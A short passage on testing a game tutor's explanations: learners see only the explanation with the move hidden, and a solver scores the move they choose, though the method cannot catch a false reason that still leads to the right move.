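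However, hiding the move would make some bad explanations easier to find, even without a human expert. A designer could give learners only the explanation, let them choose a move, and have the solver score it. If most of them choose badly, the explanation is wrong, unclear or too hard to use. When the tutor also shows the move, nearly everyone gets it right, so their choices don't reveal the problem. Testing learners with the move hidden wouldn't catch a false reason that happens to lead to the right move.
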